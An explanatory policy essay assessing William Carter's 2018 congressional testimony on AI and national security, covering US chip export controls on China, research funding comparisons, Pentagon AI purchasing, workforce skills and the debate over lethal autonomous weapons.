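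Carter sided with Cheng. He said AI and quantum technology are like computers, which have enormous civilian uses, and unlike stealth or hypersonic weapons, which are easier to control. He warned that a list covering the technologies most important to security would risk "crippling our future economic potential". He had already told Ralph Abraham of Louisiana that much of AI's military value comes from combining technologies that look harmless individually, which would make it very difficult to review each technology or deal separately.

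Cheng instead proposed a new body, perhaps within the Securities and Exchange Commission, that could make investment firms disclose their members and the sources of their money. It might also be able to pass judgment on their investments. He wanted to coordinate with allies too, since a buyer blocked in the United States might try again through a Canadian or German subsidiary. This approach does not require predicting which technologies will matter, and it directly addresses Carter's worry about disguised money.

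Carter wanted to stop deals that threatened "strategic industries", which would in effect require somebody to list those industries. A short list would have been consistent with his position, but he said little about how to keep it short.

Wolf had told the U.S. Senate committee that revising the existing controls on military and space items took hundreds of government experts seven years. He warned that emerging technologies would be harder because "no one knows precisely what these technologies are", but he still wanted a "massive" effort to identify them.

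The 2018 export control law ordered that effort. In November 2018 the Commerce Department published 14 broad categories for comment, including AI, but it turned few of them into specific controls. In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kilcrease (2023) still asked Congress for new authority to list emerging technologies for investment screening, as "a limited addition". The list of technologies did not grow out of control as Cheng and Carter had feared. But the slow progress supports their view, and Wolf's, that a technology like AI is hard to define for this purpose. Cheng's warning applies better to the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations, which grew by 140 names, most of them Chinese, on one day in December 2024.

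### Can the military still have the best technology to itself?

Carter's broader claim was that the United States could no longer base its security on the assumption that its military would have "sole access to the best technology". During the Cold War, many important inventions came from government laboratories, so the government could decide who got them. By 2018 most came from private companies, and even fitness trackers and Google Maps had some possible military use. China was also inventing things that Washington could not control.

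Carter thought that trying to control commercial technology also did harm. Companies avoided working with the Pentagon because they feared losing the freedom to sell abroad, so the Pentagon paid defence contractors to build its own, worse versions. He concluded that the American military should aim to adopt new technology faster than its rivals, which meant changing how it bought things. Brown was less willing to give up exclusive access. He warned that if China learned about a new technology at the same time as the American military, the military would lose the period of "overmatch" it had traditionally enjoyed.

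In October 2022 the United States tried something that Carter had not considered. It restricted China's access to the chips that run AI, and left AI software almost entirely alone. Anyone can copy software in seconds, and researchers publish many of their methods. An advanced AI chip is a physical product, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. That makes chips much easier to control than software. The rules have changed repeatedly:

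- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips.
- **October 2023:** It tightened the limits after the chip designer Nvidia produced versions for China that fell just below them.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system. This would also have covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.
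- **April to August 2025:** The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, then allowed them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.
- **December 2025:** Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent.
- **November 2026:** From 19 November, the Commerce Department required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

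The controls are evidence against Carter's general claim, because AI chips are a commercial technology with a huge civilian market and the United States managed to restrict them. They are also evidence against part of the DIUx analysis, in which Brown and Singh saw export controls' focus on products as a weakness. For AI, that focus made the rules workable. Brown and Singh were right that the United States would need its allies, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

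Carter's view of software has held up better. The one attempt to control AI models directly lasted four months and never came into force. Hardware controls have a limit too. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in November 2026 that the newest chip rule targets remote access, which had let Chinese companies use restricted chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

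Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that restrictions have held them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access completely. Companies have an interest in complaining about restrictions, but they also have reasons not to admit a weakness to customers and investors.

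There is also evidence that the controls encouraged Chinese self-reliance, as Carter's warning about domestic investment would suggest. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, despite years of American restrictions, and it later sold AI chips in competition with Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company was losing sales because of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. But China had been funding its own chip industry since at least 2014, well before the controls, so they cannot be the only reason for its progress.

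DeepSeek shows why the question is hard to settle. It trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rules and the United States restricted a year later. The controls may have pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, or the first rules may have been too loose to show whether the policy works.

Controls can also have both effects at once, leaving Chinese developers short of chips now while giving Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

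Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing China’s Advance to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, argue that strengthening American industry is necessary but not enough, and that the United States and its allies must also hold Chinese companies back. On AI chips, the evidence so far supports their view over Carter's, at least in the short term. It gives much less support to restricting students, because that, unlike chip controls, would deprive the United States of researchers on whom its own lead partly depends.

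## What did Carter want the United States to build, and was it built?

Carter wanted the United States to compete mainly through its own strategy, research, military purchasing and workforce, and to keep an open mind about autonomous weapons. By late 2026 the government had acted on much of this. The Pentagon opened an AI centre within six months of the hearing and later made it official policy to prefer fast commercial purchasing. Presidents issued AI strategies, but these changed with the administration, and research funding still depended on a yearly budget fight.

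### A strategy without central planning

Carter envied the Chinese government's ability to direct many organisations toward one goal, but he did not want the waste that came with it. He proposed an American strategy based on "a common understanding of the strategic goals of the nation", without costly oversight or elaborate coordination. He did not explain what would make government departments follow it.

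In the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Cheng and Carter disagreed somewhat about how much the government needed to do. Cheng recalled that President Eisenhower had relied on private enterprise and tax incentives to compete with Soviet planning. Carter replied that Americans tend to think freedom is enough to produce innovation, but that the Soviet Union had innovated in space without it. He thought the government also had to train people and help create markets.

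Speier pointed out that the White House science office had gone a year without a director. Carter said the Obama administration had assigned officials to work on important questions about AI who would have "no one to report to when they find answers". Cheng preferred leaving the post vacant to having a director who promoted cooperation with China.

Carter later found that China's plan was less centralised than he had suggested. Carter and Crumpler wrote in 2019 that the plan worked mainly as guidance and a signal to private companies, and drew heavily on two reports from the Obama White House. China was therefore already doing something close to what Carter had recommended for the United States.

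Seven weeks after the hearing, Carter's think tank, CSIS, published a detailed version of the strategy as *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* (2018). The launch announcement lists Carter first. His co-authors included Crumpler and Kinnucan, and three of the co-authors worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does most of its business with the US government. The firm also funded the project and stood to gain from recommendations for more federal work on AI.

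AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust* (2018) quotes the report as calling the "apocalyptic warnings" of some technologists "overblown", while accepting that AI raised new problems of privacy, bias, safety and control. To address these problems, the report recommends that the government lead in developing safety and ethics standards and work with companies on testing and certification. Its examples of harm include the mishandling of British patients' records by Google's DeepMind, and trading algorithms linked to sudden stock market crashes.

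Carter's proposal for standards has held up better than his dismissal of larger dangers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and the government set up an institute to test advanced models later that year. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures make it hard to treat such warnings as a fringe view, though they do not prove the danger is real. Langevin had raised the same fear at the hearing, citing Elon Musk, but Carter's answer dealt with data and international partnerships.

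President Trump issued a first strategy, an executive order called the American AI Initiative, in February 2019. The Conversation's *China is catching up to the US on artificial intelligence research* explains that the order directed agencies to invest in AI, train workers, and give researchers access to federal data and computers. Carter and Crumpler approved of its aims but wrote seven months later that "little has been done to implement" it. They put the administration's investment at $3–5 billion at best, about 0.1 per cent of the federal budget. They also thought the administration's visa restrictions and cuts to science and education worked against the order.

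Other groups kept asking for a strategy. Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2019), did so that December. In 2021 a commission that Congress had set up delivered its final report. Its leaders, Schmidt and Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "big decisions need to be made now". President Biden issued a long executive order on AI in 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

Trump's own AI Action Plan followed that July. According to CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), it contained more than 100 recommendations and came with three executive orders on infrastructure, exports and ideological bias in AI models. The plan is roughly what Carter meant by a national strategy, but a later president can withdraw it as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's order. In June 2026, Roll Call's opinion article *Electricians and plumbers will power the AI race* (2026) was still urging Congress to write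 the plan into law.

### Research money

Carter wanted more public money for basic research because companies rarely pay for work that may take 20 or 30 years to produce results. His main example was quantum computing. He told Beto O'Rourke of Texas that he would put a lot of money into it, although he accepted that it might never work at scale.

Carter argued that the United States was falling behind. He wrote that Chinese local governments had promised billions after the national AI plan came out in July 2017. Two cities alone, Xiangtan and Tianjin, had pledged $7 billion, while the whole US government spent $1.1 billion on AI research in 2015. When Langevin asked whether the figures were comparable, Carter conceded they were "not strictly apples to apples".

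The Chinese and American figures were far from comparable, because the Chinese figure was a promise with no timetable and the American one was a single year's spending. Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) notes that the American figure covered only unclassified research. Xiangtan's $2 billion was for robots as well as AI, according to a copy of one of Carter's sources in CCAS's *China-Internal*.

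Carter also got the order of events wrong. His source for Xiangtan appeared on 27 May 2017, nearly two months before the national plan. The other article he cited appeared on 20 July, the day China issued the plan, so Tianjin's pledge was almost certainly not a response to it either.

The money a city pledges may not come from the government. In May 2018 Tianjin announced AI funds worth 100 billion yuan ($15.7 billion), China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* reported. The city planned to raise the money from financial institutions, private companies and other investors, according to Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*.

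Ro Khanna of California quoted a far larger figure at the hearing, almost $150 billion of Chinese funding over five years, and no witness corrected him. The number matches the Chinese plan's 2030 target for the size of the country's core AI industry, not a budget.

Acharya and Arnold (2019) made a much more careful estimate for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They started with the Chinese finance ministry's 2018 totals and used descriptions of research projects to estimate how much of each total went to AI. Of 594 applied projects, 22 counted as AI under a strict definition and 85 under a generous one. They assumed a similar share for military research, which China does not disclose.

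| Type of research | Total Chinese government spending, 2018 | Estimated share for AI | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3 per cent | $90–290 million |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10 per cent | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10 per cent | Up to $2.7 billion |

Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in their overall estimate of a few billion dollars. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year, and they thought its spending was of the same order as planned American spending for 2020. *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, in the South China Morning Post, quotes a speaker who had told an Air Force event to expect Chinese spending of at least $70 billion by 2020.

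The estimate also weakens Carter's use of China as a model. He wanted governments to fund long-term basic research, but China spent most of its public AI money on applied work.

Carter had a stronger case on American budgets. He warned that the Trump administration had proposed cutting AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 per cent. Congress instead raised the foundation's overall budget in March 2018. Similarly, the administration proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress kept most of the money. Jensen repeated Carter's argument for CSIS in *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, warning that no export control would make up for cuts to science and a broken education system.

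More recent figures are also hard to compare. Federal agencies outside the Pentagon spent about $1.7 billion on AI research in fiscal 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, but that includes buying drones and other equipment. China publishes no equivalent total. It launched a national AI fund of about $8 billion in January 2025, but the fund invests in companies, so it is not research spending.

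Scharre questioned whether money was the problem. He told Khanna that the government would never spend as much on AI as Google and Facebook, and that its task was to get their technology into military use. The AI Index supports his point about scale, putting private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Private laboratories did most of the work behind today's chatbots.

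Scharre and Carter both saw a role for government investment. Scharre told Speier that it was important for quantum technology because companies were not ready to take on that work. Carter wanted the government to pay for the fundamental advances on which companies could build AI products. He also told Khanna that China was securing lithium and rare earth minerals with future technology in mind. In 2025, China restricted exports of several rare earths during its trade dispute with the United States.

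### Rules for commercial markets

Carter believed that the military would benefit from strong civilian markets for AI, and that legal uncertainty was holding those markets back. He told Stefanik that engineers would learn from self-driving cars how to build systems for complex, unstructured environments, and that the vehicles themselves had military uses. Companies would not invest until they knew who would be liable after an accident. In his written statement, he wrote that markets for such technologies "cannot thrive without a clear roadmap" for governing them.

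That prediction was wrong. A bill on self-driving cars passed the House in September 2017 but stalled in the Senate, and driverless taxis went into service anyway under state rules. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without a federal law on AI.

Carter and Crumpler gave a better reason for regulation in 2019. They suggested that public fear might be the greatest risk to American AI, and that the government could build trust by managing real dangers without imposing ineffective rules. Public opinion has remained a problem for the industry. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI.

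States have meanwhile written their own rules. Roll Call's article criticizes the "patchwork" and calls for a single national framework, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to halt state regulation of AI.

### Military purchasing and the AI centre

Carter praised DIUx and In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in start-ups for American intelligence agencies, because both avoided slow government contracting. But both were tiny, and he wrote that their methods "must become the norm" and that the government should tolerate "stumbles and problems" while it learned to use those methods on a large scale.

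At the hearing, Scott said the Army had taken ten years to choose a pistol. Scharre replied that the purchasing system suited an aircraft carrier, which the Navy would keep for 50 years, but not technology that changes quickly. Companies told him they disliked the red tape, the delays, the low profits and the government's attempts to acquire their intellectual property.

Khanna asked whether the Pentagon should create an AI centre. Carter said the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had "recommended exactly this", and that support from industry leaders was a good sign. Scharre agreed, provided the centre focused on bringing in private technology. Cheng thought prizes and lighter regulation would do more than "yet another bureaucracy". He added that the armed services would still have to accept AI.

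The Pentagon established the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. It merged the centre with other digital offices in 2022, then placed the combined office under its research chief in 2025. These reorganisations partly support Cheng's doubts, but they do not show that the centre failed.

The Pentagon did use AI in Project Maven, which began in April 2017 and searched drone video that analysts had been watching for 6 to 11 hours at a time, according to Defense One's *Needed* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reports that the military had used AI in operations in Iraq and Syria by January 2019.

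Carter thought companies avoided the Pentagon because they feared losing export markets. He missed the ethical objections that Maven exposed. According to the digital rights group EFF, thousands of Google employees opposed the project on those grounds, and Google decided not to continue after its contract ended. Faster contracting does not address such objections. A similar dispute broke out in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

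Purchasing moved a long way towards Carter's position. The Pentagon made DIUx permanent in 2018, dropping "Experimental" from its name, and soon put Michael Brown in charge. The unit's budget reached nearly $1 billion in 2024, still only about a thousandth of defence spending. The larger change was greater use of "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. Pentagon spending through them rose from less than $2 billion in 2016 to more than $15 billion in 2020, partly because of contracts for Covid-19 vaccines.

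In April 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and these flexible agreements. Hegseth announced a wider overhaul that November, aimed mainly at speed. The approach Carter had requested as an exception more than seven years earlier was now the official norm.

### Which skills to teach

Carter wanted more computer science in schools and more money for universities, which were losing AI researchers to companies that paid far more. In a November 2017 CSIS commentary, *The Plan to Build the Jobs of the Future Is Losing Us*, he criticised the Trump administration for creating a $200 million fund for technical education while proposing to cut $9 billion from the education department.

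Carter also disliked the term "STEM", short for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He thought it was too broad, because the country was short of AI and data specialists but had too many graduates in chemistry and biotechnology, and too narrow, because it left out critical thinking, empathy and communication. He predicted that computers would take over technical "hard skills" first, making these "soft skills" more valuable, so he proposed training a pool of technical experts alongside a much larger workforce with basic digital literacy and good soft skills.

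Recent evidence supports the first half of the forecast better than the second. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in August 2025 that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its late-2022 peak, while older developers had done much better. But they found a similar pattern in customer service, which depends on communication.

Empathy may not be safe from automation either. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, health professionals judged ChatGPT's written answers to patients' questions more empathetic than doctors' answers. The doctors were volunteers replying on an internet forum, so the study is weak evidence of how they treat patients in person.

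Carter's division also leaves out skilled manual work. The electricians and plumbers in Roll Call's headline have technical skills that AI cannot easily replace, and the AI industry needs them to build data centres.

The overall effect on employment is still uncertain. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption of the American labour market in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, writes that AI could hollow out jobs, change them gradually, create new ones, or do all three at once, and argues that governments should begin preparing before the outcome is known. The Fox News opinion article *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* says federal training money is still scattered across dozens of programmes, with no national plan for talent.

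### Autonomous weapons

William Carter's most controversial proposal was about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. In 2016 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter had said there would "never be true autonomy" in the use of force. William Carter wanted to replace "never" with "not until they can outperform human/MI collaboration" (MI is machine intelligence).

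Carter set a high standard for autonomous weapons. They would have to outperform a person working with AI and make "ethically acceptable choices about when to pull the trigger". He considered people working with AI far more effective in complex combat than machines alone, and likely to remain so for some time. Until autonomous weapons met the standard, he wanted the Pentagon to keep investing in the technology. He expected Russia and China to show less restraint, and feared that weapons able to adapt at machine speed could overwhelm American defences.

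Carter was arguing against a remark more than a policy, since a 2012 Pentagon directive, which Scharre had helped draft, already allowed autonomous weapons if senior officials approved them. The directive required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a January 2023 revision kept that standard. Scharre told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had rules for a few such technologies but no general process for the policy questions that new ones raise.

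One of Carter's sources did not support his point. He wrote that a Berkeley professor had "demonstrated" that private individuals could already build simple killing machines cheaply. He was referring to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the professor, Stuart Russell, made as a warning. Actors in the film portray attacks by tiny drones, but it does not demonstrate a working weapon.

Carter's test would also be hard to apply. Somebody would have to decide which ethical choices to measure, and a weapon that performs well in trials may fail against an enemy trying to fool it. The test conflicts with his argument about competition. If China deployed such weapons first and they worked as Carter feared, the United States would be under pressure to deploy its own before they had passed the test.

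Supporters of a ban have objections that would remain even if autonomous weapons performed better. Some think it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and that nobody could properly be held responsible for its mistakes. Others fear that cheap autonomous weapons would spread to terrorists, who would not apply Carter's test. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users cannot predict, and regulate the rest.

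The March 2018 strategy report, extracted in ThePrint's *Artificial intelligence-based warfare is the new space race among nations*, describes both the risks of military AI, including loss of control and mass killing, and its potential benefits, including sparing soldiers the most dangerous work and reducing human bias. Josh Elliot, one of the co-authors from Booz Allen, told Defense One that military AI should for now stick to narrow and often tedious analysis.

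The jamming Carter expected from China would make human control harder to maintain, because a person can approve each attack only while the link to the weapon works. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can complete an attack after jamming cuts off the pilot.

Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. In April 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2019 they produced 11 non-binding principles. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one the following year.
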